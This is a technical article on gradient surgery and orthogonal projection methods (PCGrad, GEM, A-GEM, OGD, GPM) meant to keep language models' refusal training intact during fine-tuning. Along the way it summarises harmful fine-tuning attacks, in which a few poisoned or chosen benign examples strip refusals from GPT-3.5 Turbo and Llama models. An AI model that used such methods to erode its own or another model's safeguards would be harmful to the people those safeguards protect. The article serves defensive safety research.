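# Gradient surgery and orthogonal projection for preserving safety training during fine-tuning

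## Fine-tuning, safety loss and the idea of a protected direction

Gradient surgery is a family of methods for training a neural network on one objective without harming its performance on another. AI safety researchers apply it to large language models during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model to a new task. Fine-tuning often weakens the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The proposed remedy is to estimate, at each training step, which part of the coming update to the model would weaken refusals, and to remove that part before making the update. The removal is usually an orthogonal projection, which subtracts from a vector its component along a given direction or set of directions.

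### How fine-tuning works, and what safety training adds

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how badly the model is doing. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual loss for fine-tuning, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired answer, added up over all the examples. The loss is low when the desired answers are probable.

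The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Read as a vector, the gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the weights the other way. One step of plain gradient descent is

θ_new = θ − ηg

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient on a small batch of examples, and η for the learning rate, a small number (0.00001 is typical) that sets the length of the step.

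Developers use the same process for safety training before they release a model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), a paper on how single training examples erode safety, names two common methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization. Both push a model towards answers that people prefer, and the paper gives their purpose as getting the model to refuse harmful requests. The simplest version of safety training trains the model on examples. A typical one in *Antibody* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful training data, pairs a question about making a bomb with the answer "Sorry, I cannot help you".

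An ordinary fine-tuning loss doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If the new data are maths problems, the loss measures only the maths solutions. A weight change that makes both a correct solution and a bomb recipe more probable lowers the loss, with no penalty for the recipe.

Many fine-tuning runs leave most of the weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. The number r of columns in B (and rows in A) is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A gradient under LoRA has entries only for A and B, so any direction a defence protects lies in the smaller space of those entries.

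### The provider, the customer and the safety set

Most work on this problem assumes fine-tuning as a service. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this arrangement in two stages. First, the provider safety-trains a model. Then a customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on it and hosts the result, and the customer sends requests to the hosted model. The customer controls only the choice of data, while the provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings and may filter the upload.

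Huang and colleagues give two reasons for not simply repeating the safety training after fine-tuning: a full repeat for every customer costs too much, and it may undo some of the changes the customer wanted.

The harmful ratio is the share of harmful examples in the customer's data, and it can be zero. A customer who never inspected the data may include harmful examples by accident, but Huang and colleagues also consider customers who poison a dataset on purpose to embarrass the provider or expose it to legal trouble.

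The provider holds a small trusted safety set, usually harmful prompts paired with refusals. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 such examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) uses a set 5% as large as the task data, which is 250 examples for two of its three tasks. The provider can use the safety set to compute a safety loss, which is low when the model still responds as the safety-trained model should. The gradient of that loss is called the safety gradient, and the gradient of the loss on the customer's data is called the task gradient.

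Because the provider runs the optimiser, it can alter the task gradient before each step. It cannot do this when someone downloads an open model and trains it on a private machine, so gradient surgery does not protect against such users.

### How much safety fine-tuning removes

Researchers mostly report either a harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model flags as unsafe, or an attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that the tested model complies with. The two are nearly the same in practice, because a judge model usually decides what counts as compliance. For example, Alssum and colleagues compute their attack success rate with Llama Guard 3, which Yi and colleagues use for their harmful score.

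The best-known early result came from Qi and colleagues in 2023. They used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Before fine-tuning, 1.8% of the model's answers to 330 harmful instructions received the worst possible rating. Afterward, 88.8% did. With Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, ten examples and five gradient steps raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless everyday instructions, also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting rate was higher in this test because the system prompt was different.

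Alssum and colleagues safety-trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on three tasks, once with clean data and once with poisoned data that had a harmful ratio of 0.1.

| Customer's task | Attack success rate, clean data | Attack success rate, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 66.0% | 76.7% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 6.2% | 78.3% |
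| Python code | 46.4% | 86.9% |

When one in ten fine-tuning examples is harmful, the choice of task hardly affects how much safety is lost, and a smaller share of harmful examples can also do damage. Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on 1,000 examples from a sentiment task. With 50 harmful examples among them, the model's harmful score was 34.9%. The score reached 51% when 10% of the examples were harmful and levelled off near 54%. Accuracy on the sentiment task stayed at about 94% throughout, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not notice the loss of safety.

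Results on harmless data are much less consistent. Huang and colleagues also found that pure sentiment data barely changed the harmful score, but they had picked a learning rate of 0.00001 partly because it did not raise that score much. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002 on three models and seven harmless tasks. The higher rate caused substantially more safety loss on most tasks. It usually improved task accuracy too, so anyone tuning for accuracy has a reason to choose the more damaging rate.

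The loss of safety also depends on which examples are used for fine-tuning. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched Alpaca for the 100 harmless examples whose internal representations in the model were closest to those of harmful ones. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on these, attacks succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that safety weakens more when the customer's data resemble the original safety-training data.

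Safety loss may also depend on the model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. He and colleagues used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and measured 13% after training on random examples. But the two studies used different models, test prompts and judges, so it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects a real difference in fragility. With LoRA, Guo and colleagues measured 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

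Fine-tuning sometimes has little lasting effect on safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on tasks with checkable answers and tracked both accuracy and harmfulness. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and then fell back, and in both 8-billion-parameter models it ended near its starting level. The researchers also found that after training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered safety prompts with a single meaningless character, and the judge, Llama Guard, wrongly marked many of those answers unsafe.

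Harmful examples reliably damage refusals, while harmless ones do so only in some configurations. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which tests another defence, reports a substantial safety loss from harmless maths data, though a smaller one than from directly harmful data. Success against poisoned data doesn't show that a defence works on clean data, where the damage may have a different cause.

### From a gradient to a protected direction

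An obvious way to use a trusted safety set is to mix it into the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the rate of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23%, still far above the original 1.8%. When they fine-tuned on Alpaca, adding 1,000 safety examples cut the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%. Mixing adds a pull towards safety, but the pull from the task can be stronger at any given step, which projection is meant to correct for as each update is made.

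The reasoning starts from a standard approximation. Write L_s for the safety loss and g_s for the safety gradient. For a very small change δ in the weights,

L_s(θ + δ) ≈ L_s(θ) + ⟨g_s, δ⟩

where ⟨g_s, δ⟩ is the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. A step on the customer's data is δ = −ηg, with g the task gradient. Substituting gives

change in L_s ≈ −η⟨g, g_s⟩

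He and colleagues derive this formula to estimate how training on one example changes the loss on another. They adapt it from TracIn, a method for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. The TracIn paper, *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), gives the neglected remainder as order η². Halving the learning rate therefore halves the predicted change and cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

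Since η is positive, a positive inner product means that the step lowers the safety loss, and the customer's data reinforce safety. A negative inner product means that the step raises the safety loss, and the two gradients conflict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, interprets the sign the same way for any pair of training and test examples. If the inner product is zero, the step is orthogonal to the safety gradient and the predicted change is zero, regardless of the task gradient's length.

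A model with two weights illustrates the idea. Suppose the safety gradient is (3, 0), the task gradient is (−1, 2) and the learning rate is 0.01. The inner product of the gradients is −3, so an ordinary step on the task raises the safety loss by about 0.03. It lowers the task loss by about 0.05 (the learning rate times the squared length of the task gradient, which is 5). Subtracting the task gradient's component along the safety gradient leaves (0, 2). A step using this vector does not change the safety loss, to first order, and still lowers the task loss by about 0.04, four fifths as much as the ordinary step.

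In this example, the first axis is a protected direction. Several such directions span a protected subspace, and gradient surgery keeps task updates out of it. PCGrad and related methods, which came from research on training one network for many tasks, are rules for when and how to make the subtraction.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that the curvature of the loss can bend a fine-tuning path that starts out orthogonal to the protected subspace. If we ignore curvature, projection seems to interfere even less with learning in a real model. They calculate that a random direction in n dimensions has about d/n of its squared length inside a fixed d-dimensional subspace. For 100 protected directions in a model with seven billion weights, that is one part in 70 million. By this estimate, an unrelated task should barely touch the protected subspace,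 and removing so small a part of each update should have almost no effect on learning the task.

### Four premises

The formula supports only a first-order guarantee, which holds for steps small enough that a straight line approximates the loss well. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) used the sign of the inner product to stop image classifiers from forgetting earlier tasks, and acknowledged that their test assumes that the loss is locally linear and that the stored examples represent the old task. The guarantee alone does not cover a whole fine-tuning run or extend from a safety loss to actual refusals, so anyone who recommends projection as a way to preserve safety training relies on four premises.

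The first premise is that gradient conflict causes the damage to safety. Under this premise, refusals weaken because task updates go against the safety gradient, not because of some process that the inner product of the two gradients doesn't measure. This is one of several explanations, and Guo and colleagues reject gradient conflict as the primary cause.

The second premise is that a few safety examples are enough to identify the directions to protect. The gradient on about a hundred refusals has to represent every dangerous request the model should turn down, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the set.

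The third premise is that the protected directions stay valid as the weights move. A safety gradient describes how the safety loss changes near one setting of the weights, but fine-tuning may take thousands of steps away from that setting. Recomputing the gradient during training helps only if each new estimate is good and each step is short enough for the estimate to hold.

The fourth premise is that the model can learn the task without those directions. In the two-weight example, projection removed a fifth of the progress. If the task gradient had been (−1, 0), projection would have removed all of it.

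## Projection rules from multitask and continual learning

The rules for gradient surgery were developed for multitask and continual learning before they were used in AI safety. In multitask learning, one network learns several tasks at once, and an update that helps on one task can hurt another. In continual learning, the network learns tasks one after another, and training on a new task tends to ruin its performance on the old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model resembles continual learning, with safety training as the old task. Work on continual learning often assumes that the old data are gone, but a provider with a safety set can compute a fresh safety gradient at any time.

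All the rules use the same subtraction. To remove from a task gradient g its component along another vector s, compute

g̃ = g − (⟨g, s⟩ / ‖s‖²) s

where ‖s‖² is the squared length of s. Suppose the task gradient is (4, −2) and the safety gradient is (1, 3). Their inner product is 4 − 6 = −2, so they conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 10, so the formula adds 0.2 × (1, 3) to the task gradient and gives (4.2, −1.4). The inner product of this new vector with the safety gradient is zero.

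How much projection slows progress on the task depends on the angle between the two vectors. The cosine of that angle is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, here −2/√(20 × 10), or about −0.14. To first order, an ordinary step lowers the task loss by 20η, and the projected step lowers it by η⟨g, g̃⟩ = 19.6η. The projected step therefore makes 2% less progress, and this fraction is the squared cosine. The same relation holds for any pair of vectors, because ⟨g, g̃⟩ = ‖g‖²(1 − cos²). A cosine of −0.5 would reduce progress by a quarter, and a cosine of −0.9 would reduce it by 81%.

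### PCGrad

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". At each step, PCGrad computes a gradient for every task in the batch and compares each one with the others in random order. It subtracts the component along the other task's gradient only when the inner product is negative. It then uses the sum of the corrected gradients as the update and stores nothing between steps.

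With two tasks, both gradients change. In the example, the task gradient becomes (4.2, −1.4) as before, and the safety gradient becomes (1, 3) + 0.1 × (4, −2) = (1.4, 2.8). Their sum is (5.6, 1.4), compared with (5, 1) for the original gradients. To first order, the task loss now falls by 19.6η instead of 18η, and the safety loss by 9.8η instead of 8η. Some of that gain comes from the step being 13% longer.

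For two tasks, PCGrad reduces to a weighted sum of the original gradients, by the algebra in the paper's appendix. Here the weights are 1.1 for the task and 1.2 for safety, and the shorter gradient always gets the larger weight. So when two losses conflict, PCGrad is equivalent to weighting them and recomputing the weights at every step.

With three or more tasks, the order of projection matters. Suppose a third task has gradient (−1, 0). If PCGrad projects (4, −2) off (1, 3) and then off (−1, 0), the result is (0, −1.4), which conflicts with (1, 3) again. In the other order, the result is (0.6, −0.2), which conflicts with (−1, 0). Yu and colleagues shuffle the order at each step so that no task has a systematic advantage, and this worked clearly better than a fixed order on a set of 50 robot tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival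 method, treats this dependence on random ordering as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right. It also objects that PCGrad is hard to analyse because its steps do not optimise any clear objective.

Yu and colleagues prove a fairly limited result. For two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a small enough learning rate, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the combined loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, so each projection removes the whole gradient and training stops. They extend the result to more tasks by assuming that the corrected gradient stays within 60 degrees of the ordinary one.

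"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" doesn't treat conflict as harmful in itself, since the sum of two conflicting gradients is still the correct gradient of the summed loss. According to the paper, conflict becomes a problem when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss is strongly curved. A step then lowers the dominant task's loss less than expected and raises the other task's loss more than expected. The main theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step beats one ordinary step, and the required angle depends on the gradients' lengths. A cosine of −0.2 is enough if one gradient is ten times as long as the other, but gradients of equal length would have to be exactly opposed. A provider has a simpler reason to worry about conflict, since it wants the safety loss not to rise, whatever happens to the summed loss.

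The original experiments tested PCGrad on image classification and simulated robot control, not refusals. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images divided into 20 tasks, one network trained with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. On simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in one set and about 70% of the 50 in another, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half of the tasks in each set.

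### GEM and A-GEM

PCGrad treats all tasks alike. Gradient Episodic Memory, or GEM, corrects only the gradient of the new task. This is the method for which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the sign of the inner product. It keeps some examples from each old task and, at every step, computes one gradient g_k for each old task k on those examples. If the new gradient g conflicts with none of them, GEM leaves it alone. Otherwise it finds the closest vector that conflicts with none:

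minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_k⟩ ≥ 0 for every old task k

The solution always has the form g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …, where no v is negative, so the search is over one number per old task. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, this reduced the number of unknowns from 1,109,240, one per weight, to about 20. With a single old task, the solution is the subtraction above, and v is 0.2 in the example.

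Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that GEM performed best when its updates went further than the constraint requires and improved the old tasks. They added a constant to each v, and 0.5 worked best in their search on all three benchmarks. In the two-vector example, this would change v from 0.2 to 0.7 and the update to (4.7, 0.1). That update lowers the safety loss by 5η, whereas pure projection leaves it unchanged, but it reduces task progress by 7% instead of 2%.

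Computing a gradient for every old task at every step is expensive. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced all the constraints with one. Their method, Averaged GEM, draws a random batch from all the stored examples and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. Then

if ⟨g, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0, use g; otherwise use g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ‖g_ref‖²) g_ref

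A-GEM's projection is the exact solution of GEM's problem when there is only one constraint. If the stored examples are a safety set, g_ref is the safety gradient, and A-GEM changes the gradient (4, −2) to (4.2, −1.4). SafeGrad, which Yi and colleagues built for language models, uses the same kind of projection.

GEM aims to keep the loss on each old task from rising, while A-GEM constrains only the average loss, so it can miss a conflict with a single task. Suppose the safety set covers two kinds of dangerous request, with gradients (1, 3) and (3, 1). The task gradient (4, −2) conflicts with the first, since their inner product is −2, but its inner product with the average gradient, (2, 2), is 4. A-GEM therefore leaves the update unchanged, and the loss on the first kind of request rises by 2η. GEM constrains each kind separately and would change the update to (4.2, −1.4).

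Chaudhry and colleagues found this difference mainly on the stored examples. On CIFAR-100, the largest drop in accuracy on any old task was 5 percentage points with GEM and 15 with A-GEM. On new test images the drops were 14 and 15 points, so GEM's stricter protection hardly extended to examples outside the memory. Average test accuracy was similar, at 61.2% for GEM and 62.3% for A-GEM. Chaudhry and colleagues describe A-GEM as about 100 times faster, but their timings suggest a smaller gap. A-GEM took 449 seconds on CIFAR-100 and GEM took 5,238, while on handwritten digits they took 477 and 3,442.

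Both methods reduced forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on 20 rotated versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with five passes through each version. Ordinary training ended with an average accuracy of 43%, while GEM reached 89%, the same as training on all the data shuffled together. GEM's accuracy also depended on how many examples it stored. On CIFAR-100, it was 48.7% with 200 examples and 65.4% with 5,120.

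### Orthogonal gradient descent

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) introduced OGD in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. OGD projects at every step, whether or not the gradients conflict, and removes many directions at once.

When the network has finished an old task, OGD takes a sample of that task's examples. For each one it computes the gradient of the network's raw score for the correct class. It then makes these gradients orthogonal to one another by subtracting from each new vector its components along the vectors already in the set. The resulting vectors v₁, …, v_N span the protected subspace. During training on the next task, every gradient g becomes

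g̃ = g − Σᵢ (⟨g, vᵢ⟩ / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

To first order, the scores on the stored examples then do not change. This is stricter than GEM's guarantee, which allows old outputs to change as long as their loss does not rise. A small enough step still does not raise the task loss, because ⟨g, g̃⟩ = ‖g̃‖², which cannot be negative.

Projecting every time can remove helpful parts of an update. If the task gradient is instead (4, 2) and the only protected direction is the safety gradient (1, 3), their inner product is 10, so the ordinary task step also lowers the safety loss. A-GEM would leave this step unchanged. OGD's subtraction gives (3, −1), which loses half of the task progress and all of the safety benefit.

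Farajtabar and colleagues have a good reason for using gradients of the scores instead of gradients of the loss. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the gradient of the scores multiplied by the error, which is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. When the network already gets an example right with high confidence, the error is close to zero, and so is the loss gradient. A safety-trained model is already confident and correct on most of its safety set, so its loss gradients there are tiny, and their directions may be a poor guide to what its refusals depend on.

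Storing whole gradients takes a lot of memory. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) states that the memory needed grows in proportion to N × d for N stored gradients with d entries each, and that every step takes a similar number of multiplications. Farajtabar and colleagues kept 200 gradients per task and saw little benefit from more. At two bytes per entry, 200 gradients would take 2.8 terabytes for a model with seven billion weights, but only about 1.7 gigabytes with LoRA at rank 8 on 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096.

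OGD also keeps its stored gradients fixed. Farajtabar and colleagues assume that the old data is no longer available, so they compute the gradients once, at the end of the old task, and reuse them as the weights change. They argue that a large network usually has a good solution for both tasks close to the old one, where the stored gradients are still roughly right. Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealised setting in which the gradients of the outputs stay fixed throughout training. They then examine how real networks depart from this setting, and stress the importance of changes in these gradients.

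In the original experiments, a small network learned five digit tasks in a row and was then tested on the first. When each task used a different pair of digits, accuracy was 98.6% with OGD, 92.9% with A-GEM and 88.2% with ordinary training. When the tasks differed in how the image pixels were shuffled, A-GEM did better than OGD, with 85.5% against 79.5%. OGD was sensitive to high learning rates, and all the methods did badly when the tasks were very different, such as when digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

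### Gradient projection memory

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) introduces GPM, which records what must be preserved for the old task by storing directions in each layer's inputs. This takes less memory than storing directions in the space of all weights. GPM relies on a property of linear layers, the matrix multiplications that contain most of a network's weights.

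A linear layer takes an input vector x and produces the output Wx. Output i is the sum of W_ij x_j over all inputs j. If the weight W_ij grows slightly, only output i changes, at a rate of x_j. Write δ_i for the rate at which the loss changes with output i. By the chain rule, the rate at which the loss changes with W_ij is δ_i x_j. In matrix form,

gradient with respect to W = δxᵀ

For a single example with input x, every row of a linear layer's weight gradient is a multiple of x. The gradient for a batch is a sum of such matrices, so its rows lie in the span of the batch's inputs.

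Now apply the resulting step to an input x_old from the old task. With one new example x_new, the output on the old input changes by

ΔW x_old = −η δ ⟨x_new, x_old⟩

If the new input is orthogonal to the old one, the old output does not change. If it isn't, GPM can make the update orthogonal. Let M be a matrix whose columns are orthogonal vectors of length one that span the old inputs. GPM replaces the gradient G by

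G̃ = G − G M Mᵀ

Each row of G̃ is orthogonal to every old input, so G̃x_old = 0.

The two-vector example also applies to a layer with two inputs and one output. Suppose a safety prompt gives this layer the input (1, 3), and a customer's example gives it (2, −1) with δ = 2. The gradient is 2 × (2, −1) = (4, −2), and an ordinary step changes the output on the safety prompt by 2η. GPM changes the gradient to (4.2, −1.4), which leaves that output unchanged. The output on the customer's example moves by 9.8η instead of 10η, again a loss of 2%.

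This guarantee, unlike those of the other rules, does not depend on small steps. A linear layer's output is exactly linear in its weights, so G̃x_old = 0 means that its output on old inputs stays the same at any learning rate. The next layer then receives the same inputs as before, and so on to the top of the network. This works only if nothing else in the network can change, so Saha and colleagues used networks without bias terms and fixed the settings of the normalisation layers after the first task.

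The weight changes that leave a layer's output the same on a given set of inputs form a null space. GuardSpace, a defence for language models, builds on this idea. LoRA changes a layer's weights by adding the product BA, so if every row of A is orthogonal to each old input x_old, the added output BAx_old is zero for any B.

### How the threshold sets the size of the subspace

The inputs to a real layer usually have at least a small component in every direction. Protecting all of those directions would prevent the layer from learning anything new, so GPM protects only the main ones.

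After each task, it runs a sample of examples through the network (between 100 and 300 in the experiments) and collects each layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix R. It then computes the singular value decomposition of R. This gives a list of orthogonal directions and, for each one, a singular value σ that measures how strongly the inputs extend along it. The squares of the singular values add up to the total squared length of all the inputs. GPM keeps the k strongest directions, where k is the smallest number for which

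σ₁² + … + σ_k² ≥ ε × (sum of all σ²)

Suppose a layer has singular values of 10, 5, 2 and 1. Their squares (100, 25, 4 and 1) add up to 130. A threshold ε of 0.95 requires 123.5 of that total, so the top two directions are enough. A threshold of 0.99 requires 128.7, which takes three. At ε = 1, GPM would protect all four directions, so a layer with only four inputs could not learn anything more.

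Saha and colleagues used thresholds from 0.95 up to nearly 1. Lower values left old outputs less stable and led to more forgetting. GPM ranks directions by how much of the inputs they carry, not by how much the old behaviour depends on them. If a refusal depended on a weak feature of the prompt, GPM could leave that direction unprotected.

The protected subspace grows with each task. In one run on ten pixel-shuffled versions of MNIST, GPM protected 60 of the second layer's 100 input directions after the first task and all 100 after the sixth. The layer's weights could no longer change, so the network had to learn the last four tasks with its other layers. In another experiment, with five unrelated image datasets, GPM had protected 78% of the available directions by the end.

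GPM still outperformed the earlier rules in tests by Saha and colleagues. On the ten pixel-shuffled tasks, average accuracy was 93.9% with GPM, 83.6% with A-GEM and 82.6% with OGD, while training on all the tasks together reached 96.7%. GPM also needed about 400 times less memory than OGD. When the network learned one digit per task and then had to choose among all the digits without being told which task an image came from, GPM reached 70.7%, while a method that replayed generated copies of old data reached 81.8%. That setting is arguably closer to a language model's, since the model isn't told whether a prompt calls for a solution or a refusal.

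### When old and new inputs overlap

The projection that gives GPM its guarantee also limits how much the model can learn from new examples whose inputs lie mostly in the protected subspace. The gradient from a new example points along that example's input, and GPM removes the part in the protected subspace. If the customer's example gave the two-input layer (2, 6), which is parallel to the safety prompt's (1, 3), nothing would remain of the gradient after projection. If 90% of an input's squared length lies in the protected subspace, a step changes the layer's output on that example by only a tenth as much as it would without projection.

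This could be a serious limit for language models. A maths question and a request for bomb-making instructions share common words, grammar and chat formatting, so many of a layer's inputs probably overlap. Overlap can also be useful, because if the customer's data contain harmful requests similar to those in the safety set, the same subtraction removes most of what the layer would have learned from them.

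Unrelated tasks interfere less with one another, but each adds more new directions to the memory, as the five image datasets did. This growth matters less for a provider who protects safety training once and then fine-tunes on a single customer's data.

### What the differences mean in practice

| Rule | What it stores | When it projects | Directions it removes | When it computes them | Guarantee |
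|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCGrad | Nothing | Only on conflict | One for each conflicting task, in turn | Every step | With two tasks, neither loss rises, to first order |
| GEM | Old examples | Only on conflict | Up to one for each old task | Every step | No old task's loss on stored examples rises, to first order |
| A-GEM | Old examples | Only on conflict | One | Every step | The average loss on a sample of stored examples does not rise, to first order |
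| OGD | Gradients of old outputs | Always | Many | Once, after each old task | Outputs on stored examples do not change, to first order |
| GPM | Main directions of old layer inputs | Always | Many in each layer | Once, after each old task | Layer outputs do not change on inputs inside the subspace |

Conditional rules keep updates that help the old task, and some evidence suggests this is worthwhile. Yu and colleagues compared PCGrad with a method that pushes the cosine between every pair of task gradients towards zero, even when the gradients agree, and PCGrad did much better on ten robot tasks. However, they were training all the tasks together and wanted the tasks to help one another. A provider who only wants to keep refusals unchanged may accept losing some helpful updates for stable outputs.

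Removing more directions from the task gradient protects more behaviours but leaves less room to learn the task. In a model with two weights, removing two independent directions would block all learning. A model with billions of weights has far more room, at least if the task gradient is not concentrated in the removed directions.

Recomputing the directions keeps them current but requires an extra gradient calculation at every step. Frozen directions take little computation to use, but they can go out of date. OGD's directions do so as soon as the weights have moved far enough to change the gradients. GPM is less prone to this because its projection keeps each layer's inputs from earlier tasks almost constant. With a threshold below 1, however, small changes get through and can accumulate in the deeper layers.

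The optimiser can undo any of these projections. GEM, A-GEM, OGD and GPM all used plain gradient descent in their original experiments, which moves the weights exactly along the corrected gradient. Most language model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which rescales each entry of the gradient according to its recent size. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, so it would turn the corrected gradient (4.2, −1.4) into roughly (1, −1). The inner product of that vector with the safety gradient (1, 3) is −2, so the step raises the safety loss. To keep the first-order guarantee, a provider would have to project the update after Adam has rescaled it.

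## When task gradients and safety gradients conflict

The first premise behind projection is that task updates weaken refusals by going against the safety gradient. Researchers compare this conflict across models and datasets using the cosine of the angle between the task and safety gradients, which has the same sign as their inner product but doesn't depend on their lengths. It ranges from −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed to 1 when they point the same way.

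### What a small cosine means

Over a whole model, the cosine between task and safety gradients is usually close to zero, but even a small negative cosine can reflect real conflict. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√n in magnitude. LoRA at rank 8 on 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 trains about 4.2 million parameters, so the typical chance cosine is about 0.0005. A cosine of −0.05 is about 100 times that size, which is far too large to be chance.

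The 1/√n baseline assumes gradients point in random directions, which real gradients don't. *Safety at One Shot* (2026), a paper on repairing fine-tuned models with a single refusal example, reports that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, so different safety examples push the weights in nearly the same few directions. Task gradients come from the same network processing similar text, so they may share some of those directions. If both kinds of gradient lay mostly within the same 400 directions, the typical chance cosine would be 0.05. A better baseline would be the cosine between safety gradients and the gradients of tasks known to leave refusals intact.

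A small conflict can still do harm if it persists. When the cosine between the task and safety gradients is −0.16, a task step raises the safety loss 16% as fast as a step of the same length straight up the safety gradient. Over 1,000 steps, changes of this size add up in full if they all have the same sign, but mostly cancel if their signs are random, leaving about 32 steps' worth. Removing the conflicting part of each step reduces progress on the task by only the squared cosine, or 2.6%.

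### Conflict and the harmful ratio

Yi and colleagues, who developed SafeGrad, measured how the cosine changes with the harmful ratio:

| Harmful ratio | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The paper doesn't state the training step or which safety loss was used. The figures presumably come from its default experiment, which trained Gemma-3-4B on film-review sentiment. In a separate measurement at a harmful ratio of 0.25, the cosine similarity stayed negative throughout training.

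The trend matches the first premise's prediction, but the strength of the conflict doesn't track the amount of damage very well. A straight line between the first two cosine measurements crosses zero at a harmful ratio of about 0.07. Yet the undefended model's harmful score was already 34.9% at a ratio of 0.05 and close to its ceiling by 0.1, while the cosine at 0.25 was still less than a third of its value at 1. Either a very slight average conflict can cause most of the damage over a thousand steps, or the average cosine doesn't capture everything that contributes to the damage.

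### The clean-data puzzle

Yi and colleagues found that task and safety gradients did not conflict on average when the fine-tuning data was clean. Yet fine-tuning on clean data can still weaken refusals badly, as harmless maths data did in experiments by Alssum and colleagues.

The puzzle may come partly from comparing different tasks. In those same experiments, clean film-review data did far less damage. If Yi and colleagues used film reviews to measure the cosine on clean data, the premise predicts that they would find no conflict. They report no harmful score at a ratio of zero, so their data can't confirm or rule out this explanation. A better test would measure the cosine on clean maths problems or Alpaca, which do weaken refusals.

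There is also a limit on how far damage and conflict can come apart. With plain gradient descent and small enough steps, adding up the first-order formula over a whole run gives

change in L_s ≈ −η(⟨g₁, s₁⟩ + ⟨g₂, s₂⟩ + …)

where g₁ and s₁ are the task and safety gradients at the first step, and so on. The safety loss can't rise under these conditions unless the gradients conflict somewhere along the way. If it rises and researchers see no conflict, they may have looked at the wrong moment or averaged the conflict away.

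Averaging cosines can hide a conflict because it ignores gradient length. Suppose that in nine steps out of ten the task gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with the safety gradient, and in the tenth it has length 4 and a cosine of −0.25. The average cosine is 0.02, the same as the clean-data figure. But if the safety gradient has length 1 throughout, the inner products add up to 0.45 − 1 = −0.55, and the safety loss rises. Averaging the inner products would reveal the conflict. If other examples in the same batch outweigh a conflicting one, the batch as a whole does no first-order harm.

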